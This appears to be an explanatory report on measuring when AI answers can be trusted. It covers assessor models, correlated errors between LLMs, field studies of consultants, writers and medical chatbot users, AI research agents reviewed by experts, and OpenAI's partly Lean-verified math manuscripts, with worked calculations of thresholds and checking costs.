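An assessor is a small statistical model that estimates an LLM's chance of answering a question correctly before the LLM has seen it, without relying on what the LLM reports about itself. To build one, a tester takes thousands of questions that the LLM has already answered, with each answer marked right or wrong. The tester turns the text of each question into a list of numbers and trains the model to predict the marks from those numbers.

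The user then picks a threshold. Questions that score above it go to the LLM, and the rest go to a person or another system. Raising the threshold leaves fewer wrong answers but sends more questions elsewhere, and how many more depends on the assessor's discrimination. The table shows the largest share of questions the LLM can take at each error rate, assuming the LLM would get 75% of all the questions right and the assessor's scores for right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width.

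| Assessor's AUROC | Up to 20% of answers wrong | Up to 10% wrong | Up to 5% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 82% | 24% | 3% |
| 0.8 | 90% | 55% | 26% |
| 0.9 | 93% | 75% | 58% |

An AUROC of 0.7 seems adequate in the first column only because the LLM's 25% error rate was already close to what the user would accept. A user who can accept at most one wrong answer in 20 would have to handle 97% of the questions some other way.

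*PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that scores each LLM together with an assessor that predicts its failures. Scoring only the assessor would favour an LLM that always fails, since its failures are perfectly predictable, while scoring only the LLM would ignore the value of predictability. The paper gives the example of two self-driving cars. One never misses a pedestrian by day but often does at night, and the other makes fewer mistakes overall but makes them at random. The first is safer because its owner can avoid using it at night.

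The researchers paired 41 LLMs with 12 simple assessors each and trained the assessors on questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. On other questions from the same exam, most assessors did only slightly better than guessing, and the best had AUROCs of about 0.7. The best pairs could accept a good share of questions at a 20% error rate but far fewer at 10%. At error rates below 5%, every pair could accept almost none.

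These assessors are weak, and the researchers meant them as a baseline for others to improve on. They may still predict better than people do, since Pacchiardi and colleagues cite a study in which human forecasts of GPT-4's success were barely better than chance.

One assessor estimated GPT-4o's chance of answering each question correctly. Among the questions GPT-4o got wrong, those with the highest estimates were short and mostly looked straightforward. Among the questions it got right, those with the lowest estimates were very long, and many were about law or engineering. The researchers think the estimates were reasonable and attribute the surprises to GPT-4o. But the estimates resemble what a person would have guessed, and an assessor that has learned only that long legal questions tend to be hard won't predict a mistake on an easy one.

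The assessors did worse on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of tasks they had not trained on, and different pairs performed best there. The assessor that Zhou and colleagues later trained on demand ratings also did worse on unfamiliar benchmarks, with an average AUROC of 0.75. If an LLM is right 75% of the time, an AUROC of 0.75 would let a user accept about 40% of questions at a 10% error rate, assuming the user has the right threshold for the new benchmark.

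### A second system's answer

Suppose two systems answer the same yes-or-no questions and each is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 10% × 10% = 1% of questions. If each is wrong on 60% of the questions the other gets wrong, both are wrong on 6%.

| | Independent errors | Overlapping errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 81% | 86% |
| They disagree | 18% | 8% |
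| Both wrong | 1% | 6% |
| Error rate when they agree | 1.2% | 6.5% |

If the two systems' errors are independent, the second system exposes nine out of ten of the first one's mistakes. If their errors overlap, it exposes only four out of ten, and an answer that both systems give is still wrong 6.5% of the time, not much better than the 10% for one system alone. The rate of agreement by itself would mislead users, because the pair with overlapping errors agrees on 92% of questions and the pair with independent errors on 82%.

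Goldman's condition for trusting a consensus of human experts also applies to LLMs. A second opinion adds evidence only if it would be less likely to agree with the first when the first is wrong. LLMs learn from much of the same text, which is a reason to doubt that a second LLM's opinion meets this condition.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. It used two large collections of test results, one with 349 models and the other with 71. The 60% in the example is a different rate, how often one model is wrong when the other is. Both rates matter when a question has more than two options. If the two systems in the example gave the same wrong answer in only half of the cases where both were wrong, they would agree on a wrong answer on 3% of questions instead of 6%.

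Models often gave the same wrong answer, and more accurate models did so more often. Two of Meta's Llama models, one built from a model like the other, gave the same answer on 97% of the questions that both got wrong. A Google model and one from the company Writer did so on 99.87%, although the companies have announced no connection. An undisclosed link or a fault in the data seems more likely than two separately trained models agreeing that often. A buyer who wanted an independent check could easily have picked that pair.

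*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, and raises this as a concern for using one AI system to supervise another. If this trend continues, a second opinion from another good model would catch a smaller share of the remaining errors as models improve.

Some of the similarity may come from faulty test questions. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models missed 160 of the roughly 12,000 questions in MMLU-Pro. If the models had picked among the nine wrong options at random, about 23% of them would have chosen the most popular one. The actual share ranged from about 23% to 100%. When all 37 models agree on one answer and the answer key has another, the key may be wrong. Strong models get most of the sound questions right, so faulty questions would make up a larger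 share of their recorded errors and make the models look more alike. Faulty questions can't explain every shared error, but they could exaggerate the trend.

A less accurate checker can be more useful than a more accurate one if its mistakes overlap less with those of the system it checks. Suppose an AI system is wrong 10% of the time and a person is wrong 20% of the time, independently of the AI. When the two agree on a yes-or-no question, they are wrong 2.7% of the time, compared with 6.5% for the two AI systems with overlapping mistakes. But they disagree on 26% of questions instead of 8%, and somebody has to resolve those. BrainBench gives some reason to expect people to make different mistakes from AI systems, since the items that were hard for LLMs had little in common with those that were hard for neuroscientists.

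The person has to answer before seeing the AI's answer, though. Participants who saw GPT-3.5's answer and explanation first mostly repeated them, and were about as accurate as the model (51% for participants, 52% for GPT-3.5).

### Moving to a new topic

All three methods require deciding how much evidence is enough, and a rule that works on one topic can fail on another even if the method separates right answers from wrong ones equally well on both. For example, a user might take the assessor with an AUROC of 0.7, keep the threshold that held errors to 10%, and move to a harder topic where the LLM is right only half the time. Even if the assessor's scores for right and wrong answers are spread exactly as before, 25% of the accepted answers will now be wrong.

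The same can happen to a user who relies only on answers with a stated confidence of at least 90%. Michael and colleagues found models most overconfident on the hardest questions, so this rule is likely to let through the most errors where the model is weakest. But asking a model for its confidence requires no training data from the user, and if that confidence falls on hard questions, even by too little, the user still gets some warning. An assessor trained on other topics must also recognise what makes the new questions hard, and both sets of results on unfamiliar benchmarks show that it does this less well.

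None of these studies tried all three methods on the same unfamiliar questions. Pacchiardi and colleagues mention an earlier assessor that outperformed the LLMs' own confidence across more than 100 tasks, but that doesn't settle how the two compare on new tasks. Disagreement is the only warning certain to hold on a new topic, because if a question has a single right answer and two systems give different answers, at least one of them is wrong. Agreement is much less reliable, because it depends on how much the systems' errors overlap on the new topic, which nobody knows until someone has marked a sample of their answers.

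Even a small sample can be useful. Suppose a law firm tuned its acceptance rule on leases and now checks 60 employment questions, taken at random from those the rule would accept. If all 60 answers are right, the 3/n rule puts the error rate among accepted answers below about 5%. If three are wrong, the acceptance rule needs a stricter threshold for employment law or doesn't work there.

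## Field studies and expert review: AI on real work

Marking a sample of answers shows how often an AI system is wrong. At work, however, a person usually handles the system's answer and may correct a mistake, overlook it or add a new one. Field studies measure the finished work, so they come closer to showing a buyer whether people do better with the AI than without it.

### A task to defeat GPT-4

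In the best-known field study, Dell’Acqua, McFowland and colleagues gave realistic assignments to 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. The phrase "jagged technological frontier" comes from their paper, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, which circulated from September 2023 and appeared in the journal *Organization Science* in March 2026 (Harvard Business School, *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust*, 2026).

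The researchers randomly assigned the consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short overview of how to write instructions for it. Some consultants were given 18 subtasks that involved developing a product and planning its launch. According to Business Data Solutions' *Dell’Acqua et al. — Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026), a summary of the paper, those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more subtasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced work of 40% higher quality.

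The other consultants got a business case that the researchers had designed so that GPT-4 would get it wrong. To solve it, they had to combine the figures in a spreadsheet with what people had said in interviews. Of the consultants without AI, 84.5% reached the correct answer, compared with 60.0% and 70.6% in the two groups with GPT-4, an average difference of 19 percentage points.

Because the assignment was random, we can be fairly confident that GPT-4 caused the drop. If the groups were about the same size, each had about 126 members, and the 19-point drop has a margin of error of about 9 points either way. The gap between the two GPT-4 groups could be chance. If GPT-4 always got the case wrong, and every consultant who had it either adopted its answer or did as well as the consultants without it, then about 23% of the consultants with GPT-4 adopted its wrong answer.

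One task is enough to show that AI can make skilled professionals worse at something they would otherwise do well, but not how much of a consultant's work is like that. The researchers chose the task because GPT-4 would fail at it, much as DeepMind's designers kept only the simple questions that at least one model had got wrong. So a firm can't weigh the 40% gain against the 19-point loss without knowing how much of its own work resembles each task.

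Dell'Acqua and colleagues describe the tasks that AI helps with and those it makes people do worse as seemingly similar in difficulty. Their difficulty is hard to compare because the tasks also differed in kind. A product launch plan can be better or worse, and a fluent draft will usually earn some credit, but the business case had a correct answer, so equally fluent advice could be worthless.

GPT-4 is also more than three years old. A current model might well solve the case, and the same experiment would then show a gain. The size of the loss, 19 points, is specific to GPT-4 in 2023, but the way it happened doesn't depend on the model. Some people who would have been right on their own accepted a wrong answer. Better models should leave fewer tasks where that can happen, though people may check the model's answers less carefully on those tasks.

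### The GenAI wall

In the consultants' experiment, people followed a system that was wrong. Another field experiment suggests that people can also spoil a system's good work. Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues (2025) asked in *The GenAI Wall Effect* whether generative AI (GenAI) lets people from one occupation do the work of another. Bojinov, a member of the team, and Candelon, a co-author of the consultants' study, described the results in *Hitting the ‘GenAI wall’* (Candelon and Bojinov, 2026).

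The experiment took place at IG, a British financial technology company. Web analysts, who regularly write articles for IG's website, were the specialists. Marketing staff did related work but didn't normally write such articles, and data scientists and software developers did no similar work. Everyone outlined an article and then wrote it, some with IG's own AI tools and some without.

Without AI, the web analysts wrote clearly better outlines than the marketing staff or the technologists, but the three groups' outlines were statistically indistinguishable when they used AI. In writing the article, marketing staff with AI still matched the web analysts, but the technologists did not.

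Interviews afterwards suggested that this was because the technologists edited the AI's drafts as though they were technical documents. They cut text they took for marketing spin, made articles too short to do well in search engines, and removed the lines that invite a reader to act. One data scientist admitted having "added random stuff" to make an article sound more like marketing.

Candelon and Bojinov say that writing the article fell outside AI's frontier. That description seems wrong, because the marketing staff had the same tools and produced articles as good as the specialists'. If the interviews are right, the technologists struggled because they couldn't recognise a good draft. Grading the drafts before and after editing would be an easy way to check this. If the unedited drafts scored higher, the technologists' edits made them worse.

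Candelon and Bojinov don't report how well the marketing staff wrote without AI, so the staff may already have been able to write such articles. They also don't report scores or group sizes, and small groups can be statistically indistinguishable even when one is noticeably better.

To separate the limits of a system from the limits of its users, researchers need to measure the system alone, people alone, and people using the system. A large medical study made all three measurements.

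### Chatbots and medical decisions

For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 adults in the UK. Each participant read up to two of ten medical scenarios and responded to each as though it had come up at home. They chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the medical conditions that had led to their choice. Three doctors wrote the scenarios and agreed on the right action for each, and four other doctors listed the relevant conditions.

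The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would. Most of the control group searched the internet or relied on what they knew. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models, 60 times each.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
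| Model names one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone picks the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

Participants with a chatbot named a relevant condition at most 34.5% of the time. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high, which works out at no more than 48%. The chatbots made no significant difference to whether participants chose the correct course of action, which they did 43% of the time overall.

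On average, the models named a relevant condition 95% of the time when given the whole scenario, but only 69% of the time in conversation with participants. Both the participants and the models contributed to this drop. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations, and in 16 of them the participant's first message left out important information. The models also made mistakes. Two participants described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

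The rest of the loss came when participants decided which suggestions to believe. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, little better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. One participant explained their choice by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident", which people might reasonably rely on when judging a doctor's advice.

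Users were only partly to blame for these results. A doctor who hears a vague complaint asks about other symptoms, and a medical chatbot for the public needs to do the same. The models also had difficulty choosing the right course of action without users involved. Given the whole scenario, they chose correctly only 56.3% of the time on average, so even a user who passed on every detail and followed the advice would have been wrong more than 40% of the time.

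Users with some training may gain much more. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomized trial of 68 students, those with an LLM ranked the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. This fits the idea that people need some knowledge of a field to use an AI's suggestions, but the cases and the task were different, so training may not explain all of the larger gain.

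Training isn't always enough, either. Bean and colleagues cite one study in which doctors with an LLM were only marginally better at diagnosis than doctors without one, and another in which AI didn't improve radiologists' reading of chest X-rays. In both studies, the AI did better alone than the doctors did with it. The doctors may have lacked a way to tell when the AI was right and they were wrong.

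### Why the exam pass did not carry over

Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 questions from MedQA, a collection based on medical licensing exams, chosen to match the conditions in their scenarios. The models mostly scored above 60%, roughly the human pass mark, a result that would normally reassure a patient. In several cases a model scored over 80% on the questions for a scenario, but fewer than 20% of the participants using it got that scenario right.

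The writer of a medical exam question has already done much of a doctor's work by choosing the relevant facts, putting them in medical language and listing the possible answers. Patients have to decide for themselves what to mention, and may not know that a stiff neck matters. Medical schools teach students to draw such facts out of patients, so the exam's validity as a measure of doctors' competence doesn't extend to models that passed without that training.

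Bean and colleagues also report that the exam scores were largely uncorrelated with how well participants did, but each score rests on only about 24 questions (236 questions spread over ten scenarios). With so few questions, a true score of 80% could easily come out anywhere between 64% and 96%, and that much noise would hide a moderate correlation. The size of the gap between the exam scores and the participants' results is much harder to attribute to noise.

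Simulating the conversations didn't work well either. When LLMs played the patients, they did better than the real participants had, and their results only weakly predicted which scenarios people would find difficult. Bean and colleagues conclude that developers should test medical chatbots with real users before releasing them.

The participants weren't ill, and someone in pain might describe their symptoms more fully, or might panic and leave more out. The three models are also from 2024. Newer ones may ask better questions, but we can't tell from higher exam scores whether they do.

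### Research without an answer key

Bean and colleagues could mark every response because doctors had agreed on the answers in advance. Much professional work has no agreed answers. Nobody can look up the right answer to a new research question, for example, so experts have to judge the work itself.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personas that LLMs adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data given to a certain type of model has changed. The researchers who wrote each paper then reviewed the agent's work on the same question. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation. The agents couldn't find the answers online because the papers were unpublished, and the reviewers were good judges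 because they had spent months on the same questions.

Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and further credit for experiments. The reviewers gave one paper a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections.

The agents did the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and fixed nearly every technical fault they met. Their initial ideas resembled those of the original authors, but the agents abandoned good ideas after small, weak tests. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few signals that didn't work and concluded that no signal of that kind could work, which its reviewer called a "huge leap".

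Both agents also spent less than half of their model budget and broke the conference's nine-page limit. They could consult AI reviewers, including a separate agent that saw only the finished paper, and these reviewers raised many of the objections that the experts later made. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Kirgis and colleagues see promise in the reviews, since a system that can recognise bad research could help to train one that does better. But they point out that both papers were bad, so an AI reviewer that rejected everything would have looked equally perceptive.

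Even people who study AI for a living had trouble predicting which parts of the job the agents would fail at. The team had asked 12 of its members for predictions beforehand. Of the 11 who answered a question about technical errors, nine wrongly expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. Ten of the 12 correctly expected the agents to take shortcuts that a skilled researcher would avoid.

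Plenty of people are excellent engineers and poor researchers, so this is not necessarily another case of jaggedness. It is unusual, though, to read widely and run competent experiments quickly, then write a final paper that reviewers can hardly follow. An employer who saw only the experiments would probably have expected a better paper.

### What two rejections can support

Two cases are weak evidence of how often agents would succeed. A system that could answer half of all such questions well would still fail both a quarter of the time. The 3/n rule is too rough for so small a sample, but the exact calculation gives a 95% upper limit on the success rate of 1 − √0.05, or 78%, so the two rejections rule out only success rates above that.

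The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Both facts could have made them harsher. But failures such as the broken page limit, the unspent budget and the exploration that stopped 37 hours early don't depend on anyone's taste.

A fair comparison would also need people working under the same limits. The original work took months, and a human researcher with six days might have written a bad paper too. An agent can do more in six days than a person can, but lack of time wasn't the whole problem, because the agents finished with hours to spare and their own AI reviewers would have rejected the papers.

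Case studies are better at showing how something fails than how often. Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' logs to see where each project went wrong. They repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, and nearly all the same failures appeared, which makes it less likely that the failures came from one model or one piece of software. But this was only one more attempt at a question they had already used, and they accept that agents might do better on research that needs less creativity.

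### Proofs that a computer can check

A mathematical proof can be checked without judging its author. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts that an unreleased model had largely produced. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI says it also published versions of many of the proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check a proof step by step.

If Goldman's stranger in the street hands you a Lean proof and the computer accepts it, it doesn't matter whether the stranger is a professor or a nine-year-old, or how often they have been wrong before. With a checker like this, pass@k is the right measure of a system.

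People still have to check that the formal statement means what the author claims. Suppose someone tries to prove that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, a famous unsolved problem, but accidentally defines "prime" to mean "odd". The computer will accept a one-line proof, because any even number is 1 plus an odd number. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* makes the same general point, that mathematicians must still assess a result's assumptions and importance.

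Most of the October results lacked even this protection. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after the release because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others to repair proofs and correct claims. Those 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, which is only a minimum for the error rate because nobody could have read the rest carefully in a day.

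Using the checked results as a track record would make the unchecked ones look more reliable than they are. All the results came from the same model, and all the checked ones passed, but the checked ones aren't a random sample. Nobody can complete a Lean version of a faulty proof without repairing it first, so the faulty proofs collect among the unchecked results. Suppose that 90 of every 100 results are correct, and that 42 of the correct ones have Lean proofs. Then 48 of the 58 unchecked results are correct, or 83%.

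OpenAI had also chosen what to publish. The model had attempted roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, and the manuscripts fall into 372 groups of related results. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants OpenAI to also publish the problems the model couldn't solve. Anyone who wants to know what the model is good at needs a list of its failures, although the list wouldn't affect whether any particular proof is right.

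Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Mathematicians could estimate how many contain errors by refereeing a random sample of the unchecked manuscripts. Infobae reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts related to his own field, number theory, rather than a random sample. He found that only seven seemed relevant to him and only one had a Lean proof.

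Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, said that OpenAI should have announced the Lean-checked manuscripts first. OpenAI had been more careful with a smaller release, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, in which it says that its staff helped to formalise the computer-checked proofs and that it takes responsibility for their correctness. Readers of an unchecked October manuscript have to referee the proof themselves or wait for someone else to do it.

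### The cost of checking

That work can be slow even for experts. In *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems. He found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. If refereeing each manuscript took one expert a working week, refereeing all 722 would take that expert about 16 years. According to OpenAI, the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking.

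With Lean, the work of checking a proof shifts from reading it to formalising it. Epoch AI describes an 18-page proof by an OpenAI model whose Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because the proof relied on a deep result that Lean's library didn't yet contain. AI can write the Lean version too. Mint reports that OpenAI's model took 88 hours to produce its proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and that formalising and verifying it took another 17 hours. If that ratio were typical, there would be little excuse for releasing a proof without a formal version, but one case can't show that it is.

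Outside mathematics, somebody usually has to check by hand. Suppose that a job costs D to do yourself and C to check, and that the AI is right with probability p. If checking catches every mistake, and you redo the job yourself whenever you find one, the average cost of using the AI is:

C + (1 − p) × D

Using the AI saves time only when C, the time spent checking its work, is less than p × D, where p is the chance that the work is right and D is the time the job takes without AI. For a ten-hour job, checking must take less than nine hours if the AI is right 90% of the time, or less than three hours if it is right 30% of the time.

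Sometimes it makes sense not to check. If an undetected mistake costs L, checking is worthwhile only when:

C < (1 − p) × (L − D)

If a mistake on the same ten-hour job would cost the equivalent of 50 hours, a check is worth at most 48 minutes when the AI is right 98% of the time, and up to eight hours when it is right 80% of the time. A manager who relies on a 98% success rate from a different kind of task will skip checks that were well worth making.

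The Straits Times' *How can we tell good AI from bad?* describes work by the economists Catalini, Hui and Wu, who use the term "runaway risk zone" for tasks that are easy to automate but hard to check. An engineering calculation falls in this zone if a flaw in it would go unnoticed until the building's first storm. Better AI may enlarge the zone by automating harder tasks, which are often harder to check.

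Kirgis and colleagues ran into the same problem in their own study. They studied only two papers because the reviews took experts days. Experts are best placed to judge whether AI can do expert work, but judging it takes time away from their own research.

Some mistakes are also much easier to catch than others. A tenant can ask a chatbot to quote the clause its answer depends on, and check it against the lease in a minute. This will expose an invented clause but not an exception in a schedule at the back. To rule that out, the tenant has to read the whole lease, which is most of the work they wanted the chatbot to do.
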